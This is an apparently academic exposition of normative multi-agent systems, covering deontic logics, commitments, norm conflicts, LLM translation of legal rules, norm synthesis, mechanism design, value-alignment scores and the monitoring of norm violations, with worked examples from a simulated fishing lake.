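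Input/output logic, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, starts from the observation that "report your catch" is neither true nor false. It treats a norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement, with facts as input and requirements as output. Jones's norms are (always, go), (go, tell) and (don't go, don't tell). If the input is that Jones isn't going, applying all three norms produces "go", then "tell" because of "go", and also "don't tell". The remedy is to set aside as few norms as possible to make the output consistent with the facts. The first norm is set aside because "go" contradicts the fact that Jones isn't going. Without "go", the second norm no longer produces "tell", so the only output is "don't tell".

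Defeasible deontic logic works with rules that have exceptions. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, apply it to an Australian code for telephone companies. Two of its rules look roughly like this:

- $r_1$: complaint $\Rightarrow O\,\neg$close
- $r_2$: complaint, consent $\Rightarrow P\,$close

A separate list records which rule takes priority when two conflict, and here $r_2$ overrides $r_1$. To prove a conclusion, the program first finds a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It must then show that each rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one. If the customer has consented, the company may close the complaint. Otherwise, $r_2$ doesn't apply and the ban remains in force.

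However, an exception is different from a violation. Unlike Jones, a company that closes a complaint with consent has not broken a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that one earlier defeasible solution can capture this difference. Defeasible deontic logic handles it with compensatory obligations, which form a chain such as "report the catch; failing that, pay a fine". Violating the duty to report triggers the duty to pay, and the violation stays on record.

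### A norm that a program can check

Suppose the simulated lake from GovSim no longer publishes the catches, so the agents have to report them. The designer wants a norm along the lines of "report the catch before the next season, or pay a fine". A program needs it in more detail:

| Part of the norm | Content |
|---|---|
| Who it binds | Every agent |
| Activating condition | The agent lands fish in season $s$ |
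| Required state | The registry holds the agent's report for season $s$ |
| Deadline | The start of season $s+1$ |
| Sanction | The agent must pay a fine before the start of season $s+2$ |

The norm creates a separate obligation for each agent and each season. The next table follows the obligations for season 1.

| Moment | Event | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 1, fishing | A and B land 10 tonnes each, C lands nothing | Active | Active | Inactive |
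| Season 1, discussion | A files its report | Fulfilled | Active | Inactive |
| Season 2 begins | B still hasn't reported | Fulfilled | Violated, fine due | Inactive |
| Season 2, discussion | B files its report late | Fulfilled | Violated, fine due | Inactive |
| Season 2 ends | B pays | Fulfilled | Violated, fine paid | Inactive |

B has violated one obligation and fulfilled another. Filing the report late does not change this, because the norm does not require a report after the deadline. If the designer needs the figures even when they are late, the norm must keep the duty to report in force until B files.

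B can violate the norm only if the norm has a deadline. Without one, B could always report later, so the trace would never show a violation. Even with a deadline, the monitor has to detect that a report is missing. By contrast, an agent violates a prohibition such as "take no more than 10 tonnes this season" as soon as its catch exceeds 10 tonnes, but nobody can say that it has complied until the season ends.

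The English sentence "report the catch or pay a fine" could also mean that the agent has a choice, $O(\text{report} \lor \text{pay})$, in which case B has complied perfectly and the fine is a fee for not reporting. The trace and the payment are the same on either reading, but which reading the designer chooses matters for the system-level goal. If the designer needs the reports to work out next season's quota, five agents that pay the fee and report nothing leave the designer not knowing how many fish there are.

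The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation by what follows from breaking it. In his definition, $Op$ means that if $p$ is false, then necessarily $s$, where $s$ stands for something like being liable to a sanction. The word "violated" in the table plays much the same role as $s$. It marks B as liable whether or not anyone collects the fine, while an agent that had paid to be excused from reporting would not be marked.

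### Commitments

An agent owes its catch report to the whole group, but many obligations come from one agent's promise to another. Munindar Singh's theory of commitments covers these. *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, by Artikis and Pitt, describes a version in which a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a content that the debtor owes it to the creditor to make true, and a context group that settles disputes between the two. Later notation often leaves out the group and adds a condition. For example, *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, by Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), uses $C(x, y, r, u)$ to mean that $x$ commits to $y$ that if $r$ holds, $u$ will hold.

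Suppose B offers A 4 tonnes of fish for staying ashore in season 3. This gives

$$C(\text{B}, \text{A}, \text{A lands nothing in season 3}, \text{B gives A 4 tonnes by the start of season 4}).$$

At first the commitment is conditional, and B owes nothing. If A goes fishing, the condition fails and the commitment expires without anyone having broken it. If A stays ashore, the commitment becomes unconditional, or "detached". B then either discharges it by handing over the fish or violates it by letting the deadline pass.

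The two agents can also change the commitment along the way:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment comes into force |
| Discharge | Debtor | The content becomes true and the commitment ends |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws, possibly at a price |
| Release | Creditor | The debtor no longer owes anything |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor |
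| Assign | Creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor |

In practice, a commitment differs from an ordinary obligation mainly in that the creditor can release the debtor. A can let B keep the fish, but A can't excuse B from reporting its catch, because B doesn't owe the report to A. Singh expresses that kind of duty as a commitment to the context group as a whole.

Commitments suit systems whose agents come from different developers, because a monitor can track commitments from the agents' messages without knowing how the agents work internally. Dam and colleagues want language models to create commitments from ordinary conversation. In their example, a human team leader tells a coding agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours." (A pull request is a proposed change to the code.) The system turns this into a commitment with the condition PR_Submitted and the content Review_Within_24h.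 If a debtor breaks a commitment, a new one can replace it as a contrary-to-duty obligation, for instance to pass the work to another reviewer.

The example also shows that a translation can settle questions of meaning without anyone noticing. The leader seems to be talking about one pull request, but the formula could cover every future one. The 24 hours could run from the promise or from the submission, and the label Review_Within_24h doesn't specify which. Dam and colleagues present a plan for future systems and don't measure how often such translations are right.

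### What counts as a report

Artikis and Pitt doubt that commitments are enough to specify something like an auction. A bidder may owe the seller money, but first someone has to establish which messages count as bids and who is able to make one. Similarly, for the fishing norm, someone has to establish whether B has reported its catch if it mentions in the discussion that it took "about ten".

A constitutive rule settles this kind of question. It has the form "X counts as Y in context C", which comes from the philosopher John Searle. For example, a message to the registry that gives the season and the tonnage counts as a report at this lake. In *Norms in MAS*, a chapter in the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues, Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues use the example of money. Centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, then promissory notes did too, and now most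 money is data in a computer. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues point out that handing over goods counts as a sale only under certain rules. The seller has to own the goods, not merely possess them, and the sale then transfers ownership.

Rules like these also create powers. An agent has institutional power if its action, performed in the right role, changes what holds in the institution. A chief librarian, for example, can waive the lending rules. An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. If the registrar has orders to refuse late reports but accepts B's anyway, it has broken a norm, but the report may still count.

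Constitutive rules also determine to whom an action is attributed. Noriega and colleagues treat each agent in an online market as representing a person or organisation, its principal. What the agent does in the market counts as something its principal did in the real world, so the regulations bind the principal. They compare the principal to a business owner who hires an accountant to prepare a government filing and still bears the consequences if the filing breaks the rules.

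Electronic institutions combine roles, messages and norms in one piece of software, although Artikis and Pitt point out that they don't represent institutional power explicitly. Their inventors began by studying fish auctions, and the design still looks like one:

- **Roles**, such as buyer and auctioneer, determine which messages an agent may send.
- **A shared language** fixes the format of the messages and the meaning of the terms in them.
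- **Scenes** are the separate activities, such as registration or bidding. Each is a diagram of states in which a message moves the scene from one state to the next.
- **A map of the scenes** shows how agents in each role can move between them.
- **Norms** impose obligations and prohibitions on what agents say in the scenes.

Artikis and Pitt describe one form for such norms that is similar to the table for the fishing norm: OBLIGED (message) BEFORE (message) IF (condition). For example, a buyer in an auction is obliged to pay before the auctioneer closes the auction, if the buyer made the winning bid. The deadline here is an event rather than a clock time.

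These tools can also check a set of norms for consistency before any agent takes part. In the work up to 2008 that Artikis and Pitt survey, the check covered only the strict rules about which messages must follow which, and left out norms in the OBLIGED form. Its running time could grow exponentially with the number of variables and their possible values. An institution also controls only what happens inside it. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can make it impossible to overdraw an account but can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, the registry can reject a report with no tonnage on it, but it can't stop an agent from landing fish without reporting them.

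### When norms conflict

Agents that act for several parties can easily end up with conflicting norms. Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, define a conflict as a situation where fulfilling one norm causes an agent to violate another. In a direct conflict, the norms concern the same behaviour by the same agent, such as an obligation to publish its catch and a prohibition on publishing it. Indirect conflicts are harder to find. For example, the lake authority might require every agent to publish its catch before the next season, and two months later the company that owns agent D might instruct it not to disclose anything about the company's business.

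The two norms, an obligation $Oq$ about catch figures and a prohibition $Fp$ about business information, have no words in common. They conflict only because catch figures are business information, and a program can't detect the conflict unless someone has recorded that fact as $q \to p$. Standard deontic logic would then derive $Op$ from $Oq$, which contradicts $Fp$, so this one conflict would make the whole set of norms inconsistent. Practical systems need a way to contain such conflicts so that the other norms remain usable.

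In the survey by Santos and colleagues, most methods rank the norms. Lawyers have long ranked norms by three principles, which give different answers for agent D.

| Method | What D should do |
|---|---|
| The norm from the higher authority wins | Publish, if the lake authority outranks the company |
| The more recent norm wins | Keep quiet, because the company's instruction is newer |
| The more specific norm wins | Unclear: the authority's norm covers less information, but the company's covers fewer agents |
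| Someone restricts the scope of a norm | Publish, if the company adds "except where the lake authority requires it" |

Restricting a norm's scope resolves the conflict without discarding either norm. The company still keeps everything else secret, and D can comply with both norms. But someone must have the power to rewrite one of them and must spot the conflict in time. Some systems look for conflicts at design time, while others leave the agents to deal with them as they come up. In some systems, the outcome depends on the agent's character. In one design, a "selfish" agent lets its own desires override its obligations. Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every system.

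A designer who uses priorities should therefore choose the principle before the agents start work. If D can pick the principle after the conflict appears, it can justify either publishing or keeping quiet.

### Formal norms and plain-language norms

A designer of language-model agents can skip the formal version and write "report your catch honestly before the next season, or pay a fine" in each agent's prompt. The agents can act on this wording without translation, and it covers cases that the formal version misses. According to the table, an agent fulfils the norm as soon as the registry holds its report, even if the figures are invented. The word "honestly" rules out invented figures, misleading units, and catch that the agent secretly moves to a friend's boat. To rule these out formally, the designer would have to think of each trick and write a condition for it.

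When norms are stated in ordinary language, nobody can be sure how an agent, or a monitor that reads its transcript, will interpret them. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested this with everyday norms. In a typical scene, someone asks for "the mug" when there is one clean mug and two dirty ones. If the person is serving drinks, they probably want the clean one, because the norm is to use clean things, but if they are cleaning up, they probably mean a dirty one. Even the strongest models tested were inconsistent, sometimes across nearly identical scenes, and particularly when norms were implicit or in conflict.

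People didn't agree much either. Abrams and colleagues showed scenes to 210 participants and kept 51 in which the object indicated by the norm won or tied the vote. Even in these, the share of answers that picked only that object ranged from 65 per cent for one norm (don't clean things that people are using) to 31 per cent for a conflict about tidying a library. Many other answers included it along with something else. The models may have struggled partly because the norms had no single reading.

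Some researchers try to get the advantages of both by having language models translate plain text into logic. Translating by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues report, from anecdotal evidence, that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. Deciding whether a rule is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission is the easy part. *PolicyKG* (2026) classified 443 rules from institutional policies in this way. A small language model, Mistral 7B, got 86.9 per cent right, while a simple statistical classifier that counts words and looks for markers of obligation and permission got 90.3 per cent. Horner and colleagues found no wrong labels in their main experiments.

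Getting the whole rule right, including its conditions, is harder. Horner and colleagues gave several models, all since superseded, 22 short passages from the Australian telephone code on complaints. They compared the rules the models produced with 52 that experts had written for the same text. One of the best systems, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other passages from the code, produced 45 rules. Of these, 36 (80 per cent) matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, so the system found 69 per cent of the experts' rules.

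Some of the mismatches may not have been mistakes. The scoring matched each expert rule with at most one generated rule, so a model lost marks for splitting a rule into several correct parts. The experts' rules also left out some things that were in the text, such as a company's obligation to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment. Some models included this obligation and lost marks for it.

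Other errors would matter a great deal to a monitor. Models sometimes joined conditions with "and" where the code had "or", which can make a rule apply far too rarely. Horner and colleagues also give an example of an incomplete translation that lists four situations in which a company may close a complaint but omits the ban on closing it otherwise. Every rule is correct, but a monitor that used only those rules would never report a violation, because nobody can violate a permission.

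The experts' version isn't a perfect standard either. Horner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. Only about 3 per cent of their rules agreed, even when compared by meaning rather than wording. After the coders settled on a common set of terms and rewrote the rules, again separately, between 26 and 53 per cent agreed. Much of the disagreement had evidently been over which terms to use for the things in the text, so it probably helps to settle the vocabulary, including what counts as a report or a complaint, before anyone, human or model, translates the norms.

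## Choosing norms that bring about a goal

A designer who can write a norm precisely must still decide which norm to write. For the lake, a few lines of arithmetic gave a quota of 10 tonnes. A warehouse has far more possible states, and its designer may not know which rules would work. In norm synthesis, a program searches for a set of norms under which the system meets its goal. The program needs some description of how the agents behave, and the methods differ mainly in what that description assumes. The oldest methods assume that every agent obeys the norms. Later methods assume that only some agents obey, assume that each agent follows its own interests, or work only from recorded traces.

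### Social laws

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal model, a social law specifies the conditions under which agents may not take certain actions. The designer also marks some states as "focal", meaning an agent might have to start from or reach them. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, as long as the other agents obey the law.

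Suppose two robots share four squares arranged in a ring. At each time step, a robot can stay where it is or move one square clockwise or anticlockwise. The robots start on different squares and can't see each other, and a customer may send either of them to any square. They collide if they end up on the same square or try to swap places. If a law must forbid the same actions for both robots on every square, there are eight possible laws, one for each set of actions it could forbid.

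| Actions the law forbids | What can happen | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A robot drives into one that is standing still | No |
| Staying | The robots meet head-on | No |
| Clockwise | A robot drives into one that is standing still | No |
| Anticlockwise | A robot drives into one that is standing still | No |
| Clockwise and anticlockwise | Nobody moves | No |
| Staying and clockwise | Both robots circle anticlockwise and never meet | Yes |
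| Staying and anticlockwise | Both robots circle clockwise and never meet | Yes |
| All three | The robots have no legal action | No |

Under either of the useful laws, a robot reaches any square within three ticks. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the same idea works on a grid of $n$ by $n$ squares, where all the robots follow one snaking loop through every square. This avoids collisions, but a robot may have to travel almost the whole loop, nearly $n^2$ steps, to reach the square next to it.

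They found a much better law for robots that can see the neighbouring squares. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first. A robot leaves the streets only to enter the block that contains its destination, where a prescribed route keeps it from hitting other robots. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a journey that would take $t$ steps on an empty grid takes about $t + 2n$. A journey of $n$ steps therefore takes roughly three times as long as on an empty grid. A robot with a broken sensor could not follow this law, though it could still follow the snake.

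Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, propose two criteria for choosing among several useful laws, minimality and simplicity. Artikis and Pitt explain that a minimal law forbids as little as possible, while a simple one relies less on the agents' capabilities and is probably quicker to learn. Both useful laws for the ring are minimal, because lifting any ban in either law would make collisions possible again.

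### Why useful laws are hard to find

Checking every candidate soon becomes impossible. If the law for the ring can differ from square to square, it can forbid any subset of the 12 combinations of square and action, which gives 4,096 candidates. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, where robots can stay or move in four directions, there are 460 combinations and more than $10^{138}$ candidates.

Having many candidate laws doesn't by itself make the search hard, because a clever method might skip most of them. But Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed law quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but nobody knows a method that finds a useful law that quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve every other NP-complete problem quickly.

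The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which can be pictured as a warehouse where a robot has to visit a row of stops in order. For each leg between stops, the robot can choose among three aisles, each of which it would have to use in a particular direction. For the first leg, it could drive up aisle 1, up aisle 2 or down aisle 3. Driving up an aisle works only if the law forbids driving down it, and vice versa. The designer therefore has to choose a law that gives each aisle a direction and leaves at least one usable aisle on every leg. Making aisle 1 run upwards may open the first leg but block the seventh, so the designer can't choose each aisle's direction separately.

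The aisles correspond to variables in 3-SAT, which can be true or false, and each leg corresponds to a clause that can be satisfied in three ways. Every 3-SAT puzzle can be translated into a problem about social laws of this kind. A program that always found useful laws quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem.

Shoham and Tennenholtz don't consider this result entirely negative, because a designer only has to find the law once, before the robots start work, so a slow search is acceptable. They also identify easier cases, such as a robot whose state splits into a few components, like location, orientation and arm position, with only a few laws affecting each component. A law about closing windows, for instance, doesn't affect where a robot can drive.

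A useful law provides a strong guarantee, because each agent's plan works whatever the others legally do. But the guarantee holds only if the model of the agents' actions is complete and correct and every agent obeys the law. It also covers only what individual agents can reach, so the fishers could all remain free to reach any part of the lake while together they catch all its fish.

### What happens if only some agents comply

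Later work tests whether norms achieve a system-level goal. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) represents the system as a map of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is a step that one agent can take. A normative system is a set of forbidden arrows, and it must leave at least one legal arrow out of every state so that the system never gets stuck. To test it, a program deletes the forbidden arrows and checks whether the goal holds on the remaining map. To test partial compliance, the program deletes only the forbidden arrows of the agents that comply.

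Their example is a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent A needs the printer and a PC, B needs the printer and a scanner, C needs a scanner and a PC, and D needs only a scanner. They take turns, picking up one item at a time. Under the norm, once an agent has everything it needs, it must put it all back on its next turn. The goal is for each agent to repeatedly hold all the items it needs at once.

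| Agents that comply | Does the system meet the goal? |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes |
| A and B | No, because C and D may keep both scanners |
| B, C and D | No, because A may keep the printer |

A and B are both necessary, since the norm fails if either of them violates it. Ågotnes and colleagues define the resilience of a normative system as the largest number of agents who can violate it, whoever they are, without making it fail. Here the resilience is zero, because a violation by A alone makes the norm fail. If A leaves the conference, the norm works as long as any two of the remaining three agents comply, so the resilience rises to one. Adding a second printer would also raise it to one, without anyone having to leave, so changing the environment is sometimes an alternative to changing the norm.

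The designer of the fishing quota can do a similar calculation. Suppose the goal is for a full lake to refill completely every season, which requires a total catch of at most 50 tonnes. Suppose also that each boat can carry at most 20 tonnes. If $k$ of the five agents ignore a quota of $q$ tonnes and fill their boats, the lake refills as long as $(5 - k)q + 20k \le 50$.

| Violators the quota can tolerate | Highest quota per agent | Total catch if everyone complies |
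|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| 1 | 7.5 tonnes | 37.5 tonnes |
| 2 | 3.3 tonnes | 16.7 tonnes |

No quota can withstand three violators, because together they would take 60 tonnes. A quota that tolerates even one violator reduces the group's catch by a quarter in every season when all the agents comply. If there were no limit on how much a boat could catch, every quota would have a resilience of zero, because one agent could empty the lake.

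For a goal like this, which must hold on every possible path, extra compliance never does harm, so the program can quickly check the worst case, where only the reliable agents comply. Extra compliance can do harm if the goal is for something to remain possible. For example, the designer of a one-way corridor might want the repair robot to be able to reach a breakdown by the shortest route. The robot may be able to do this while it ignores the one-way rule, but not once it complies. For goals of this kind, the program must also check every larger group of compliant agents, which Ågotnes and colleagues prove is about as hard as finding a social law.

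### Norms that need a memory

Some goals cannot be guaranteed by any norm that depends only on the current state. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes a producer that makes one item at a time for two customers, both of whom keep ordering. The goal is to fill every order eventually. When both customers are waiting, a norm could forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. Either ban leaves one customer's order unfilled forever. Without a ban, the producer may still serve the same customer every time.

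The customers can solve this by taking turns, but the norm then needs a record of whose turn it is, because the same action in the same state is legal on one occasion and illegal on the next. Huang and colleagues call such norms dynamic, and their extra power makes finding a suitable one much harder. Deciding whether a suitable norm exists is NP-complete for norms without memory but EXPTIME-complete for dynamic norms, which means that every method takes exponential time in the worst case for dynamic norms.

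Checking whether a norm achieves a goal is easier than finding one that does, so it makes sense to have a program test norms proposed by another source. Language-model agents already propose norms to each other. In the GovSim reproducibility study, for example, the five agents agreed on a fishing quota that their overfished lake could no longer sustain. A checker programmed with the lake's rules would have rejected it. Such a check requires a correct model of the environment, which GovSim's designers have but the designers of most real systems don't.

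### Norms for self-interested agents

A designer can try to make compliance worthwhile instead of tolerating violations. Ågotnes and colleagues note that this isn't always possible, and that penalties are hard to impose in large systems like the internet. Where penalties are possible, the designer can use mechanism design, the part of economics about choosing rules for self-interested participants.

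The earlier game, in which two fishers can each hold back or grab, shows the effect of a penalty. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Without a fine | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A grabs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a designer forbids grabbing and assumes the fishers will obey, the designer deletes the second row and column and predicts that each fisher will get 2. But whatever one fisher does, the other gains 1 by grabbing, so self-interested fishers ignore the norm and end up with 1 each.

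Now suppose a fisher that grabs has to pay a fine of 1.5.

| With a fine of 1.5 | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| A grabs | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Grabbing is still possible, but each fisher now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the one the designer wants. Any fine above 1 would have this effect. With a fine of 0.5, both fishers would still grab, and each would end up with 0.5 after paying it. A norm with too small a sanction can therefore leave the agents worse off than no norm.

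Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, turn this reasoning into a general test. They write a norm as two rules. For parking, the first rule could classify leaving a car without paying as a violation, and the second could impose a fine of 50 euros for it. The designer lists the sets of preferences the agents might have and states which behaviour is desirable for each. The norms succeed if, for every set, the desired behaviour occurs in every equilibrium of the resulting game.

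The test needs to cover every equilibrium because a norm can create a good equilibrium without removing a bad one. Suppose a fisher pays a fine of 2 for grabbing, but only if the other fisher complains, and a fisher that also grabbed never complains. If one fisher holds back, the other gets 1 by grabbing and 2 by holding back, so both holding back is an equilibrium. But if both grab, neither complains, and a fisher that switched to holding back would drop from 1 to 0. Both grabbing is therefore also an equilibrium, and the norm fails the test. The designer would need a way to move the fishers from the bad equilibrium to the good one, which is the same problem as changing an established convention.

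In Bulling and Dastani's model, sanctions can also change facts in the environment. In their example, two players each show heads or tails, and the designer wants to avoid the outcome of a mismatch. The sanction changes that outcome so that the mismatched moves become impossible, and it therefore works as regimentation. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that sanctions this powerful could steer agents almost arbitrarily. They suggest restricting sanctions to certain facts, which would make them weaker but more natural.

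Finding such norms is harder than finding a social law because the questions are nested. The designer asks whether there is a set of norms such that, for every combination of strategies, either the goal holds or some agent could gain by deviating. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" adds a level of difficulty. *Norm-based mechanism design*, a longer article from 2016, places checking a given set of norms at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and deciding whether a suitable set exists at the third. NP-complete problems are at the first level.

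If a set of norms passes the test, the designer no longer has to assume that agents will obey them. This holds only if the designer knows what the agents want, the agents work out which strategy serves them best, and every violation is detected. These conditions are hard to meet with language-model agents, because their preferences are not explicitly specified. A fine in a prompt changes behaviour only if the model acts as though it wants to keep its money, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether it does.

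### Norms from good and bad traces

A designer who has no model of the agents may still have records, or traces, of what they did. Dell'Anna and colleagues label each trace good or bad, and a program searches for a norm that agents violate in every bad trace and in no good one. The program considers conditional norms with deadlines, like the duty to report catches at the lake. Agents violate such a prohibition if the forbidden state occurs at the same time as the condition or later, and the deadline hasn't passed in between.

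Suppose the records describe cars near a school, and each state is either entering the school zone, leaving it, driving fast or driving slowly. The records don't directly show whether a car driving fast is inside the zone.

| Trace | What the car does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast, enters, slow, leaves, fast | Good |
| 2 | Enters, slow, leaves, slow | Good |
| 3 | Fast, enters, fast, leaves | Bad (accident) |
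| 4 | Enters, slow, fast, leaves | Bad (accident) |

A general ban on driving fast doesn't fit these traces, because the car in trace 1 drives fast without causing an accident. A ban that starts when the car enters the zone and never ends also fails, because that car speeds up again at the end. The ban has to start when the car enters the zone and end when it leaves. Only traces 3 and 4 violate this norm, so it classifies all four traces correctly.

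Other norms also fit all four traces. One starts the ban when a car enters the zone or drives slowly, and ends it when the car leaves the zone. Under this norm, a driver who slowed down for a bend in the countryside couldn't speed up again until they next left a school zone. No trace shows a car slowing down outside the zone and then speeding up, so the program has no basis for choosing the first norm over this one, though a person comparing them would immediately see that the first is the sensible one.

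For some sets of traces, no norm of this form can separate the good traces from the bad. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a good trace with the states $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and a bad one with the states $s_1, s_1, s_2, s_3$. The only difference is that the system spent one step longer in the first state, and a conditional norm can't distinguish traces by the number of steps spent in a state. The records may also omit a relevant fact. If they list the catches at the lake but not the stock, two seasons of 50-tonne catches look the same whether the lake started with 100 tonnes or 80, although only the lake that started with 100 can sustain those catches. The designer then has to record more facts before the search can succeed.

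With four possible states, there are 4,096 ways to choose which states trigger a prohibition, which it forbids and which end it. With 20 there are more than $10^{18}$. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for both prohibitions and obligations, again using a reduction from 3-SAT. In their construction for prohibitions, each clause becomes a good trace in which three states stand between the trigger and the forbidden state. At least one of the three must be a deadline, or the good trace would violate the norm. As with the aisles in the warehouse, a choice that makes the norm classify one trace correctly may make it misclassify another.

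Designers often have a norm already, and the people affected may be used to it. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore also study minimal revision, where the program searches for a norm that classifies the traces correctly and differs as little as possible from the existing one. If the existing norm is the ban that begins at the school and never ends, adding "until the car leaves the zone" is enough. Finding the smallest sufficient change is NP-complete too, so starting from a norm that nearly works doesn't make the problem easy in general.

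This method assumes less about the agents than the others do, but it guarantees only that the norm fits the recorded traces. Perhaps the accidents in traces 3 and 4 happened because children filled the road at the end of the school day, and the drivers were speeding because the children had also made them late. A norm against speeding would still fit the records but might prevent few accidents. The designer would have to introduce the norm and observe the results to learn whether it helps.

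### Measuring how well norms promote a value

So far a trace has either met the goal or not, but many things designers care about, such as equality or safety, come in degrees. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* describes a common way to handle these, which is to use a function that gives how strongly each norm promotes or demotes a value. Papers often use such functions without defining them mathematically, which makes them hard to compute with. The article cites earlier work by Sierra and colleagues as an exception.

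Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, represent a value as preferences over states and compute the alignment of a norm from these preferences. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) takes the same approach, in which a norm is aligned with a value to the extent that applying it moves the system into states that the value favours. A simple score of this kind averages the gain at each step. For a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the alignment of the norms $N$ with a value $v$ is

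$$\text{align}(N, v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{pref}_v(s_{t-1}, s_t),$$

where $\text{pref}_v(s, s')$ is positive if $v$ favours $s'$ over $s$ and negative if it favours $s$. If the norms allow several paths, the designer averages over them.

Suppose the value is an abundant stock of fish, and the preference for a step is the change in the stock divided by 100. The lake starts at 80 tonnes, and all five agents take their full quota if there is enough fish.

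| Season | Stock under a quota of 10 | Step | Stock under a quota of 7.5 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 to 60 | −0.20 | 80 to 85 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 60 to 20 | −0.40 | 85 to 95 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 20 to 0 | −0.20 | 95 to 100 | +0.05 |
| Average | | −0.27 | | +0.07 |

The lower quota is better aligned with abundance by about 0.33. *Measuring Value Alignment* defines this kind of comparison as the degree to which one norm is more aligned with a value than another. In a lake that starts full, both quotas keep the stock at 100 and score zero, so the score applies to a norm in a particular environment and is weak evidence about the norm by itself.

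Once norms can be scored, norm synthesis means searching for the norms with the highest score. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) presents a general method for this, based on a consequentialist view of values, which judges norms by their results. Their *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* applies the method to norms with adjustable numbers. For the lake, the program would vary the size of the quota and perhaps the fine, and keep the combination that scores best.

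Montes and Sierra also analyse how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit for a joint result. Suppose a simulated lake lasts 2 seasons without any norms, 4 with only a quota, 2 with only a duty to report catches, and 12 with both. The quota adds 2 seasons if it is introduced first and 10 if it is introduced second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The duty to report adds nothing if it is introduced first and 8 seasons if it is introduced second, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the full gain of 10 seasons. A designer who tested each norm separately would see no benefit from the duty to report.

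Values can also conflict, and Montes and Sierra include a measure of how compatible several values are under a given set of norms. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats each value as a separate objective, so a program can optimise for all of them at once even if they are incompatible. It also allows for groups of agents that hold different values. Searches with several objectives typically produce a range of options, each better on one value but worse on another, and someone still has to choose among them.

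The two quotas conflict in this way if the agents also value a large total catch. Over the three seasons in the table, the quota of 10 yields 120 tonnes and the quota of 7.5 yields 112.5, so the higher quota is better for the catch and worse for the stock. Over four seasons, the lower quota is better for both. It yields 150 tonnes, while the higher quota still yields 120 because there are no fish left to catch in the fourth season. A program that searched for the best quota over three seasons would report a conflict between the two values, and the designer would have to notice that the simulation had stopped too early.

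## How violations are detected

A fine deters agents only if someone notices the violation. The component that detects violations is called a monitor, and it observes traces and decides whether they break a norm. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith found in their 2018 survey, *Monitoring norms*, that most designs for normative multi-agent systems treated the monitor as an abstract part that few people built.

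A monitor can fail because it observes too little or because it misjudges what it observes. Logicians have mostly studied what monitors can observe. Misjudgement matters more now that language models often judge whether a norm was violated.

### What a monitor can tell apart

Suppose the lake authority can measure the stock before and after each season's fishing but can't see individual catches. It then knows only the total catch, but the norm is still a quota of 10 tonnes per agent.

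| Total catch | What may have happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 tonnes | No agent can have exceeded its quota | Compliance |
| More than 10 and up to 50 tonnes | The agents may have shared the catch equally, or one may have exceeded its quota | Undecided |
| More than 50 tonnes | At least one agent exceeded its quota | Violation |

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) models every monitor as a function $m$ that assigns to each trace $r$ the set $m(r)$ of all traces consistent with what the monitor observes. If all the traces in $m(r)$ violate the norm, the monitor reports a violation. If they all comply, it reports compliance. If some violate the norm and others comply, the result is inconclusive. For an ideal monitor, $m(r)$ always contains only $r$.

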